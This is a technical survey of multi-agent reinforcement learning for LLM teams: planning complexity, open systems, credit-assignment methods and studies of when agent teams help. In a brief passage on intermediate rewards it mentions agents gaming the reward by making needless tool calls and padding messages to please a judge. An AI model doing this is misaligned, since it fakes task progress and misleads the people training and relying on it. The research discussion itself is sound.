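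Planners can also avoid the comparison by having agents choose one after another. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) report in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* that this reduces the complexity of a basic planning update from doubly exponential to polynomial. But the planner must plan over more steps, because each joint choice becomes a series of individual ones.

### How hard the problem is

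Even two agents are enough to make a Dec-POMDP very hard. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, compare three versions of the planning problem, each with a finite horizon shorter than the number of states:

- For one agent that sees the full state, the problem is P-complete, so an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time.
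- For one agent that sees part of the state, it is PSPACE-complete, and known exact algorithms take exponential time.
- For two or more agents that each see part of the state, it is NEXP-complete, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares of a grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square without knowing the other agent's square, and the team loses a point if the two tiles break the puzzle's rules. To guarantee that they never lose a point, both agents must follow the same correct tiling of the entire grid. Finding a perfect joint policy is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle. The environment reveals each square's position one binary digit at a time, so a task with few steps can involve an exponentially large grid.

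Accepting a nearly optimal policy does not make the problem easier in the worst case. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) cites a proof that finding a policy guaranteed to be within a fixed error of the optimal one is also NEXP-complete.

For any fixed maximum number of agents, letting a team create and remove members therefore leaves the problem in the same complexity class. The new problem is at least as hard as an ordinary Dec-POMDP, which is the case where nobody uses the new actions, and it is no harder, because the slot construction turns it back into an ordinary Dec-POMDP. This argument doesn't cover teams with no maximum size. Zhang's notation permits such teams, but money, memory and time limit team size in every real harness. These are also worst-case results about guaranteed solutions, so they are weak evidence of how well a trained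 team will do on a typical task.

### Open multi-agent systems

Research on *open* multi-agent systems, where agents can come and go, is a closer precedent for LLM-based systems than the basic Dec-POMDP. For a long time, few researchers studied such systems. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) found that virtually all the work it surveyed assumed a fixed number of agents that start together.

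In the same year, Jonathan Cohen, Dibangoye and Mouaddib introduced the open Dec-POMDP, which Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, describe and extend. It has a fixed population of agents, of which only a subset, the coalition I, is active at each step. A single function gives the probability of what comes next:

φ(s′, o′, I′ | a, s, I)

Here s′ is the next state, o′ the next joint observation and I′ the next coalition. Because I′ can depend on the joint action a, the model already allows one agent to add or remove another. The model is in effect the slot construction in different notation.

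Researchers have rarely used that freedom. *Submodular Policy Learning for Distributed Task Allocation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assumes that arrivals and departures are independent of the agents' policies. In the firefighting task of Saleh Abadi and colleagues, a firefighter leaves when its suppressant runs out, and no agent can choose to leave. By contrast, an orchestrator in an LLM-based system decides when to add agents to its team.

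*PLATO* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of openness in this field: agent openness, in which agents join or leave; task openness, in which tasks appear or disappear; and frame openness, in which agents' goals or capabilities change. The orchestrator that added subtask R11 and a subagent to do it used task and agent openness, and GRANT would be an example of frame openness. *PLATO* and *TANDEM* leave frame openness to future work. Zhang calls open systems the closest precedent for changing teams, but notes that they typically leave out the messages, tool calls and reports that make up a trace.

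Ordinary algorithms may still work poorly on open teams even when there is a formal model for them. *Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems* describes joint planning algorithms for Dec-POMDPs as "not easily amended for open agent systems". One difficulty, according to *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2019), is that an agent must track whether each neighbour is present and predict whether it will stay. In standard offline methods, this adds a factor to the computation needed for planning that grows at least with the square of the number of neighbours.

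Saleh Abadi and colleagues found a similar difficulty in learning in their firefighting experiments. They compared one critic's estimates when it was given the full state with its estimates when it was given only what an agent would know when acting. The two estimates always agreed on whether an action had gone better or worse than expected when the set of firefighters and fires was fixed, but they disagreed 18.3% of the time when firefighters and fires could come and go.

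## Training a team: which agent gets the credit

Reinforcement learning makes a decision more likely if it led to more reward than expected, and less likely if it led to less. In a team, one reward depends on many agents' decisions. If the comparison of battery makers turns out wrong, the cause could be a vague brief, one bad report out of eleven, or a unit conversion error by the orchestrator, and a reward of 0 does not show which. *Credit assignment* is the task of working out what each agent contributed.

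### Classical answers

VDN and QMIX assign credit indirectly, by learning a value for each agent and combining these into the team's value. Other classical methods estimate how much reward the team would have received if one agent had been absent or had acted differently.

The *difference reward* is the simplest of these. It subtracts what the team would have earned without agent i from what it did earn:

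Dᵢ = R(whole team) − R(team without i)

Suppose subagents 1 and 2 both research company A, while subagent 3 researches company B. The comparison earns 1 if it has figures for both companies and 0 otherwise. Without subagent 3 it would earn 0, so subagent 3's difference reward is 1. Without subagent 1 it would still earn 1, because subagent 2 found the same figures. Subagents 1 and 2 therefore both get 0, although the team needed one of them.

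The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, handles such overlaps better. It is the average amount a member adds to the team's reward on joining, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. Three subagents can join in six orders. Subagent 3 completes the comparison in four of them, and subagents 1 and 2 in one each, so their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Shapley values always add up to the team's reward. The drawback is that calculating them requires the reward of every possible subset of the team. Three subagents have 8 subsets, eleven have 2,048, and a hundred have about 10³⁰.

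COMA, a MARL method from 2018, compares an agent's action with the other actions it could have taken. A central critic estimates Q(s, a), the value of joint action a in state s. COMA then subtracts the average value over agent i's possible actions b, while the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ stay the same:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | hᵢ) Q(s, (b, a₋ᵢ))

The result is an *advantage*, which measures how much better an action was than a baseline. Suppose two warehouse robots meet at a crossing. The critic gives a value of 10 if robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits, 4 if both wait, and 0 if both go and collide. Robot 2's policy waits with probability 0.8. If robot 1 goes, robot 2's baseline is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so waiting has an advantage of +2 and going has an advantage of −8. Robot 1's policy goes with probability 0.5. If robot 2 waits, robot 1's baseline is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so going has an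 advantage of +3. When robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits, robot 1 therefore gets a credit of +3 and robot 2 gets +2 for the same outcome.

COMA's sum has two terms here because each robot has two possible moves. For an orchestrator writing a 200-token brief, the sum would have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ terms. Liao and colleagues say that very little research has applied COMA and similar classical methods to LLM teams.

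### The same advantage for everyone

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for training language models, gets its baseline from a critic. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) avoids the expense of a critic by running the model several times on the same task and comparing the results. The advantage of run j is

A_j = (R_j − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

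If four runs earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, both the mean and the standard deviation are 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. GRPO applies a run's advantage to every token the model wrote in that run. If all four runs succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all 0 and the model learns nothing from the task.

*Dr. MAS* (2026) gives formulas for the simplest extension to a team, which assigns the run's advantage to every output of every agent. Suppose that in the first of the four runs, a subagent reported the capacity of the wrong plant, but the orchestrator noticed and corrected it. The run succeeded, so the wrong report gets +1. In the second run, a subagent found the right opening dates, but the orchestrator mixed up the units and the comparison failed, so the subagent's correct report gets −1.

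Such errors can average out, because good reports should appear more often in successful runs than in failed ones. But that takes many runs, and each run of a large LLM team is expensive.

Other errors don't average out so easily. Suppose the orchestrator calls a fact-checker only when something looks doubtful, which happens in the second, third and fourth runs. The fact-checker's advantages are −1, −1 and +1. They average −1/3, so training discourages whatever the fact-checker does, just because the orchestrator calls it in difficult runs. *Dr. MAS* instead normalizes each agent's rewards using that agent's own mean and standard deviation. The fact-checker's rewards of 0, 0 and 1 become −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41, which average zero.

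GRPO also relies on all the runs in a group starting from the same prompt. In a team, this is true only of the first message. *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that agents in different runs soon receive different messages, and therefore different prompts, but ordinary GRPO still compares the runs as if their prompts were the same. It would judge a subagent with a clear brief and one with a confusing brief by the same standard.

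### Agents that contribute nothing

Shared credit can even teach an agent to do nothing, like the weaker footballer who learned to stop shooting. This also happens in LLM teams whose agents take turns, although one might expect it less there because an empty contribution from one agent makes the next one's job harder. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports it in ReMA, a team of two agents that solve maths problems. One agent plans and monitors the work, and the other does the calculations. Both run the same model with different prompts, and both receive the advantage of the whole run.

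The researchers measured an agent's influence by blocking the model from attending to one of that agent's messages and recording how much the predictions for the next message changed. During training, the calculating agent's influence fell almost to zero. It often sent a blank message or repeated the plan, which left the planner to solve the problem alone. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the team scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after it. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised the trained team's score to only 75.6%.

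Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each run's contribution by its number of turns. In a successful run with an advantage of +1, each turn counts for 1/2 if there are two turns and 1/10 if there are ten. The same step is therefore reinforced five times as strongly in the two-turn run. Runs with blank or copied messages were shorter early in training, so they benefited.

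The paper also says that the formula penalises failed short runs less than failed long ones. Its theorem implies the opposite, because each turn would count for −1/2 if the short run failed and −1/10 if the long run failed. The bias towards short runs must therefore come from the successful runs.

The researchers stopped dividing by the number of turns, but this was not enough. They also gave credit for influence, which they measured by hiding a message, checking how much the probability of the next message changed, and averaging the result over similar messages from different runs. They call this measure "Shapley-inspired", although it doesn't compare subsets of the team. Finally, they trained the calculating agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that would help.

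The table gives average scores on seven maths benchmarks.

| Model size | One agent, GRPO | ReMA | Corrected team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55.08 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14 billion parameters | 58.05 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

The team did worse than a single agent trained in the same way when it used ordinary shared credit, but better with the corrections. Restoring the division by turns while keeping the other changes lowered the 7-billion-parameter team's score on one set of olympiad problems from 52.3 to 47.9. Influence is an imperfect measure of merit because a misleading message can change what follows as much as a helpful one, so the method still needs the final result to tell them apart.

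### Long runs and unseen alternatives

Zhang's survey makes two general observations about credit in LLM teams. It offers them as informal arguments, without proofs.

Shared credit becomes less informative as runs get longer. If a thousand decisions all receive the same advantage, it is hard to detect the effect of any one of them. Zhang gives no rate, because it depends on how noisy the task is, but a simple model gives a rough estimate. If n decisions contribute equally and independently to the reward, the correlation between each decision and the reward is 1/√n, and the number of runs needed to detect one decision's effect grows in proportion to n. Detecting that effect in runs of 1,500 steps, the maximum that Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5, would then take 15 times as many runs as it would with runs of 100 steps. Most academic methods in Zhang's collection were trained on runs of no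 more than about 100 steps, so their results may make credit assignment look easier than it is in the largest systems.

Runs in which the orchestrator created an agent do not show what would have happened without it. Suppose a large set of research tasks involves comparing companies, and in half of the tasks a company turns out to have sold its factories. The orchestrator always creates an extra subagent for these harder comparisons, and 90% of them are correct. It never creates one for the easier comparisons, and 95% of those are correct. In these records, runs with an extra subagent succeed five points less often. But if only 40% of the harder comparisons would have been correct without the extra subagent, it raises their success rate by 50 points. This effect can't be measured from the records because they include no harder comparisons made without the extra subagent.

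The same problem arises in classical methods such as COMA, but it is easier to solve there. A robot at a crossing sometimes goes and sometimes waits, in situations similar enough for a critic to learn from both. Two long runs of an LLM team are rarely that similar. A developer could save the team's full state just before the decision and continue it both ways, but this would require an extra run for every decision tested. Zhang found no method that assigns credit for a decision *not* to create an agent.

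A developer can reduce both problems by rewarding intermediate steps, which makes credit easier to assign. But the extra rewards give agents more ways to score well without doing the task. Zhang's examples include making needless tool calls and padding messages to please a judge.

### Crediting agents in order

Liao and colleagues base their training method, also called MARFT, on the multi-agent advantage decomposition theorem. For any fixed order of n agents, the theorem splits the advantage of a joint action into one part per agent:

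A(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ)

Each agent's advantage is the change in the team's expected reward once its action is known, given the actions before it. Suppose a planner, a solver and a verifier start with a 50% chance of solving a problem. A good plan raises the chance to 70%, a careless solution lowers it to 60%, and the verifier's correction raises it to 90%. Their advantages are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.3, so the solver gets negative credit even if the team succeeds. The advantages add up to the total change of +0.4 because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once.

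The split depends on the order of the agents, and a Shapley value can be seen as a way to avoid this by averaging over all orders. The split also depends on a critic that can estimate the intermediate chances. The main version of MARFT, by Liao and colleagues, does not apply the split. It multiplies every agent's update in a step by the same advantage, while each agent's policy takes account of the actions before it. A finer version estimates the value after every token, so it can in principle distinguish the good plan from the careless solution.

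MARFT can also update one agent at a time. If all agents changed at once, the solver would learn from plans that the new planner might never write. Updating in turn reduces this mismatch but takes longer. In theory, this method guarantees that the team never gets worse, under certain assumptions, but Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not automatically extend to the version of PPO they used.

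The experiments compared MARFT with independent PPO, in which each agent has its own critic and treats the others as part of the environment. The agents were small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion parameters for maths and 3 billion for coding. The two-agent team had a planner and a solver, the three-agent team added a verifier, and the four-agent team also had a reflector. MARFT had the higher mean score in all 24 comparisons (eight benchmarks at three team sizes), with or without shared parameters. The table's averages over the eight benchmarks mix percentages with coding scores on other scales, so they allow only a rough comparison.

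| Team size | Before training | Independent PPO | MARFT, shared parameters | MARFT, separate parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.68 | 44.76 | 48.00 | 47.86 |
| 3 | 42.11 | 43.70 | 45.94 | 46.27 |
| 4 | 40.19 | 42.31 | 45.92 | 45.36 |

MARFT won all 24 comparisons, but the evidence for each win is limited. Each score comes from a single trained model sampled five times, with no margin of error reported. Some gains are also small in absolute terms. On the AIME 2024 maths competition, the two-agent team with shared parameters solved three of the 30 problems (10%) instead of one (3.33%). The experiments also test MARFT only as a whole, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from better credit assignment.

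Bigger teams did not score consistently higher. Liao and colleagues suspect that agents built on the same small model mostly repeat one another's reasoning. When they removed the role descriptions from the prompts, the agents earned higher training rewards for most of the run in all six comparisons. The human-written roles may have slowed the agents' learning.

### Training only the orchestrator

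*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, February 2026) describes a way to avoid assigning credit to subagents. Only the orchestrator learns, while the subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. Training treats their reports as observations from the environment, like search results. In effect, the problem becomes single-agent reinforcement learning with an unusually complicated environment.

Kimi Team chose this design because whether the final answer is correct does not show how well each subagent worked. To save computing power, the team first trained the orchestrator with small subagents and later switched to larger ones.

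The orchestrator's own decisions still need credit. Its reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

- r_perf measures how well the team solved the task. Without it, the orchestrator could score well by managing a busy team that achieves nothing.
- r_parallel rewards the creation of subagents. It prevents *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself and never finds out whether delegation would help.
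- r_finish rewards subtasks that subagents complete. It prevents *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator creates crowds of subagents without dividing the task in a meaningful way.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose both weights start at 0.3.

| Run | r_perf | r_parallel | r_finish | Reward early in training | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
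| The orchestrator works alone and succeeds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Ten useful subagents, success | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 50 subagents, few finish, failure | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 50 subagents finish trivial subtasks, failure | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

Early on, the extra terms encourage the orchestrator to try delegation, so training includes runs with and without it. But on a task too hard for the team, the orchestrator could earn 0.6 by handing out trivial work, and it might learn to do that if the weights on these terms never fell.

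Once the weights reach zero, the first two runs earn the same reward. Training still encourages delegation, because Kimi Team limited the length of each run's critical path instead of its total number of steps. The team also wrote tasks that one agent working step by step would struggle to finish within its limits, and the prompts contained no instructions to use subagents.

On searches for large numbers of items, the trained system ran up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The F1 score, which combines how many of the right items were found with how few wrong ones were included, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. These figures compare the whole system with a single agent, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward. Zhang notes that the company has not published enough about its data and training for others to reproduce the result.

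### Judging each report

Freezing the subagents also prevents them from learning to work with the orchestrator. LEAD-RL, the November 2026 method from Wu and colleagues, trains both and uses the subagents' reports to assign credit among the agents.

The orchestrator receives the ordinary GRPO advantage. A separate language model, the judge, labels each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. The judge's input includes the question, the correct answer, the brief, the report and the subagent's evidence, but not the team's final answer. A report can therefore count as helpful in a failed run, for example because it ruled out a plausible wrong answer. A report is harmful only if it contains a misleading claim, so a truthful report of finding nothing is neutral. The label also becomes neutral if the judge's confidence is below 0.8.

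The label c then acts as a gate on the team's advantage A:

- g(c, A) = max(A, 0) if the report is helpful
- g(c, A) = A if it is neutral
- g(c, A) = min(A, 0) if it is harmful

In the earlier example, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the possible results are as follows.

| Report | Successful run, A = +1 | Failed run, A = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

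Shared credit would give −1 to the subagent that found the right opening dates in a failed run, and +1 to the subagent that reported the wrong plant in a successful run. The gate gives both subagents 0. It only removes misleading credit, and never rewards a good report in a failed run or penalizes a bad one in a successful run.

A final step stops large teams from dominating the training. It multiplies each subagent's credit by a weight, which falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training, and divides the product by the number of subagents with nonzero credit. Suppose a failed run has one helpful report, two neutral ones and one harmful one, and the weight is 0.3. The helpful subagent gets 0, each of the other three gets −0.3 / 3 = −0.1, and the orchestrator gets −1.

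Wu and colleagues compared four versions of their team on the BrowseComp search benchmark. The three trained versions started from the same model, which had already learned from example runs.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Helpful reports (%) | Harmful reports (%) | Steps on the critical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.50 | 27.11 | 12.89 | 403.37 |
| Orchestrator only | 70.39 | 27.42 | 11.21 | 421.76 |
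| Both, shared credit | 71.00 | 21.15 | 13.84 | 323.30 |
| Both, LEAD-RL | 73.49 | 31.52 | 9.87 | 244.22 |

Compared with shared credit, LEAD-RL raised accuracy by 2.49 percentage points and shortened the critical path by 24.5%, although the reward was not based on speed. Wu and colleagues suggest that better reports save the orchestrator from repeating searches, but they did not measure this.

Under shared credit, the share of helpful reports fell from 27% to 21%, which is some of the most direct evidence that shared credit reinforces the wrong behavior in subagents. LEAD-RL's rise to 32% is less surprising, because its training used the same kind of label.

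LEAD-RL was only 1 point more accurate than the starting model, a difference of about 13 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. Its lead over the two rival forms of reinforcement learning was larger because both made the team less accurate. LEAD-RL's critical path was 39.5% shorter than the starting model's, a much clearer improvement. The weak result for training only the orchestrator is not a fair test of Kimi K2.5, which used a far larger model and different rewards and tasks.

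### Decentralised teams with a central critic

Some LLM teams have no orchestrator to train. MAGRPO extends GRPO to a fixed set of cooperating agents. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) explains that it scores each joint run by the team's total reward and gives every agent the same advantage. This avoids a central critic, which can be compute-intensive and unstable with models as large as LLMs. *History Matters* (2026) reports that MAGRPO's developers used it for multi-turn writing and coding tasks. MAGRPO does nothing to prevent the errors of shared credit, but these should be less severe with a few agents and a few turns.

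A central critic can at least distinguish good turns from bad ones. It scores each turn by comparing the estimated values before and after it, much as Xiao and colleagues' critics did for macro-actions, but it uses all the agents' histories. If a turn raises the team's estimated chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7, with γ = 1 and no immediate reward, its advantage is +0.4. The agents receive this credit even if a later mistake ruins the run, whereas MAGRPO would give the whole run a negative advantage.

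*Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares a central critic with separate critics for each agent and with methods that have no critic. All three did about equally well on short tasks with frequent rewards. The central critic did best on long tasks or those with rare rewards, where the methods without a critic needed many more runs and the separate critics had trouble converging.

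A central critic has a more mixed record in classical MARL. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that a central critic does not necessarily improve cooperation, and separate critics often did better in its experiments. The two findings are compatible because the 2021 finding concerns small networks on standard MARL tasks. Together, they suggest that a central critic's usefulness depends on the task and is greatest when rewards come late.

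The critic also has to interpret very long text. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, from October 2026, gives each agent a small extra network that keeps a running summary of the task and the other agent. During training, this network learns to predict hidden facts about the task and the other agent's next action, and the critic uses the agents' combined summaries instead of their full histories. When the agents act, each uses only its own summary.

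The researchers tested it on six tasks for two agents. The table gives success rates or, for the two web searches, how closely the answers matched the correct ones, all in percent.

| Task | One trained agent | Central critic | Central critic with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources in Minecraft | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge in Minecraft | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| Searching in several languages | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
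| Combining several sources | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Operating a simulated phone | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| Reorganising files | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

The summaries helped on every task. The largest gain over the plain central critic, 18.3 points, came on the phone task, where one agent can look things up but only the other can change anything. But the test sets were very small, ranging from 3 bridge maps to 30 multilingual questions. On two tasks, a single agent beat the team that used the plain critic.

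Neither version fully solves the credit problem. The critic gives both agents the same advantage for a turn, so if one agent finds a vital fact while the other repeats an old search, they get equal credit. COMA's baseline would distinguish their contributions if it were possible to compare each message with the alternatives.

### Which classical tools carry over

Central critics carry over most directly from classical MARL. The calculation is the same, and the difficulty is getting a network to estimate values from long text. Advantage decomposition also carries over to teams that work in a fixed order. Parallel subagents have no natural order, so each one's credit would depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

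COMA and Shapley values are harder to transfer to LLM-based systems. Their basic question still applies, but nobody can compute the exact answer for free text and large teams. Zhang's survey describes two approximations. C3 estimates a message's effect by replacing it with alternatives, which takes computation that grows at least in proportion to the number of messages. SHARP estimates Shapley values for a fixed set of agents by sampling subsets of them.

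A changing team creates a deeper problem for Shapley values. In the battery example, the orchestrator created subagent 11 because of what subagent 7 reported. An order in which subagent 11 joins first makes no sense, because its brief would not exist without that report. Zhang lists adapting the Shapley value to such teams as an open problem.

Value decomposition suits decisions with few options. Agent Q-Mix, another method in the survey, uses QMIX-style training to choose which agents communicate, while the language models write the messages.

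Combining these methods can count the same contribution twice during training, for example if one rewards a message for its effect and another rewards the orchestrator's decision that led to it. Zhang found no published method that rules this out across all the levels of a team. Advantage decomposition avoids it among agents in a fixed order, because its parts add up exactly to the team's advantage.

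LLM teams also allow a kind of credit assignment that classical MARL lacks, because a judge can check the claims and evidence in a subagent's report, whereas a warehouse robot's decision to wait reveals nothing about its reasons. LEAD-RL uses such a judge, but it gave the judge the correct answer to compare with each report, and many of the tasks that people give to LLM teams have no such answer.

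## When the structure helps and when it costs

Even a well-trained team is a poor choice if one agent would do as well for less money. To find out when teams are worth having, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a way of organising agents. They later published a revised version in a journal as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

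### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every system the same tools and task prompts. They compared a single agent with four teams:

- In an independent team, three agents work without contact, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds.
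- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- In a hybrid team, an orchestrator directs the subagents, who can also message one another.

The table shows the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and the relative change for the best and worst teams. On Finance Agent, for example, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 28.2 percentage points, or 80.8% in relative terms.

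| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent (%) | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior analyst | 34.9 | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8 | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office tasks such as email | 62.9 | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4 | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
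| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 52.2 | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Averaged over all benchmarks and teams, the change was −0.3%.

The financial questions are easy to divide among subagents. One can research regulatory news, another a company's filings, and a third its operations, and none needs the others' results. The single agent had to do these searches one after another and covered less material.

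PlanCraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team divided this task among three agents. The first researched the recipe, although looking it up is instantaneous. The second checked the inventory, which all of them could already see. The third crafted the wall, and Kim and colleagues consider only this subtask necessary. Centralised teams succeeded on 28.2% of PlanCraft tasks, about half the single agent's rate.

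Coordination also added many turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task. Independent teams averaged 11.4 (58% more), decentralised teams 26.1 (263% more), centralised teams 27.7 (285% more) and hybrid teams 44.3 (515% more). Kim and colleagues describe these percentages as message overhead in one place and as token budgets in another, but they match the increases in turns.

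All systems were supposed to have equal compute, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A single agent taking 7.2 turns would have 667 tokens per turn. A hybrid team would spread the same budget over more turns and have only 108 tokens for each, which leaves little room for reasoning.

Other figures in the paper cast doubt on whether the budgets were equal. The single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three subagents of a centralised team could take 45 between them. Hybrid teams had a fifth as many successes per 1,000 tokens as single agents, even though their success rates were close (45.2% and 46.6%). That can't happen if both used the same number of tokens. Some of the 80.8% gain may therefore come from extra work rather than better organisation. Unequal budgets are less likely to explain the losses on PlanCraft, because extra compute should have helped the teams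 there too.

### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by 4.4. These factors are estimates, based on the text of the agents' runs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, with a single agent set at 1. They do not mean that an independent team fails 17 times as often as a single agent. The figure for independent teams is difficult to interpret even as an estimate of extra work, because agents in these teams do not coordinate, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures for them.

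The task-level factor is much simpler. It divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

(1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single)

P is the share of tasks completed. On average, independent teams completed 37.0% of tasks and single agents completed 46.6%, so the factor for independent teams is 63.0 / 53.4 = 1.18. The factor for centralised teams, which completed 46.3%, is 1.01. Kim and colleagues put the task-level factors at about 1.1 to 1.3.

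The two kinds of factor can differ this much because many errors never reach the final answer. If an orchestrator detects a wrong figure and has the subagent check it, the error adds work but the task may still succeed.

### How well the best arrangement can be predicted

The researchers also fitted an equation that predicts a system's success from the model's capability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. In this equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

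0.040 − 0.236z

where z is how far the single agent's score lies above the average, in standard deviations. The effect reaches zero at z = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, more agents tend to help. Above it, they tend to hurt, because there are fewer failures left to fix and coordination costs as much as before.

Three newer models fit the pattern. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% with its best team. Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50% with a team, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%.

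The statistical support for the exact threshold is weaker. Kim and colleagues call the falling returns their most robust finding, but the coefficient for them, −0.236, has a p-value of 0.004 in the simplest analysis and 0.105 once the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The one coefficient that passes their strictest check shows only that all systems tend to score higher where a single agent does.

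The threshold also matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But each score comes from only 20 tasks, so when a single agent's score is low, the best of the four noisy team scores will often beat it by luck.

When tested on combinations left out of the fitting, the equation correctly predicted the best of the five arrangements 87% of the time, compared with 54% for a model based only on capability and 20% for random guessing. It was much worse at predicting the scores themselves, explaining about 37% of the variation in scores it had not been fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler equation with just capability, tools and number of agents reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little. For the three newer models, the full equation predicted every time that the hybrid team would be best, but a centralised or decentralised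 team always did better.

Newer models have superseded the main models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A stronger model will score above 45% on more of these benchmarks, so teams will probably help on fewer of them. But people also give stronger models harder tasks, on which a single agent may still fail most of the time.

### Many agents at once without much time saved

The teams in that study had a fixed size and shape. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests orchestrators that form their own teams and choose a model for each subagent from a shared pool. The orchestrator has no tools and cannot see part of the task's context, so it can't do the work itself. The benchmark has 400 examples of eight kinds of task, including downloading files, writing long surveys and finding the cause of a computer failure.

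GPT-5.4 was the best of ten orchestrators, with an average score of 50.5. Single agents averaged between 17.9 and 24.4, but they ran the cheaper models from the pool, so the difference in models could explain most of the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model in both groups, averaged 23.8 alone and 33.1 as an orchestrator, when it could also call on other models. On downloading files, however, it scored higher alone (40.1) than as an orchestrator (34.3).

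Gao and colleagues distinguish between the *parallelism rate*, the average number of subagents running at once, and the *parallelism gain*, the speed-up in actual running time. Suppose ten subagents run at once for two minutes, and the orchestrator spends another 18 minutes planning and combining their reports. The job takes 20 minutes instead of the 38 it would take if the subagents ran one at a time, so the parallelism gain is only 1.9.

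Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate of the ten orchestrators, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time with fewer subagents running. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with a moderate rate. Gao and colleagues attribute such differences to waiting and repeated work. A language model also scored each stage of the orchestrators' work and gave the lowest scores to combining results, so creating subagents seems to be easier than combining their results.

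A team can even be slower than one agent. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) gave agents a working program and its documentation, but not its code, and asked them to write a program that behaved the same way. Teams running GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than a single Sol agent but took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long. Teams were fastest when the lead kept working while its workers ran, but with minimal instructions these teams scored about 6 points lower than teams whose lead waited. A lead that didn't wait often acted on partial results or finished before its workers did.

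### Newer comparisons

The coding teams that Samway and colleagues tested cost three to seven times as much as a single agent. To find out where the extra money did most good, they divided each team's gain in score by its added cost:

η = (R_team − R_single) / (C_team − C_single)

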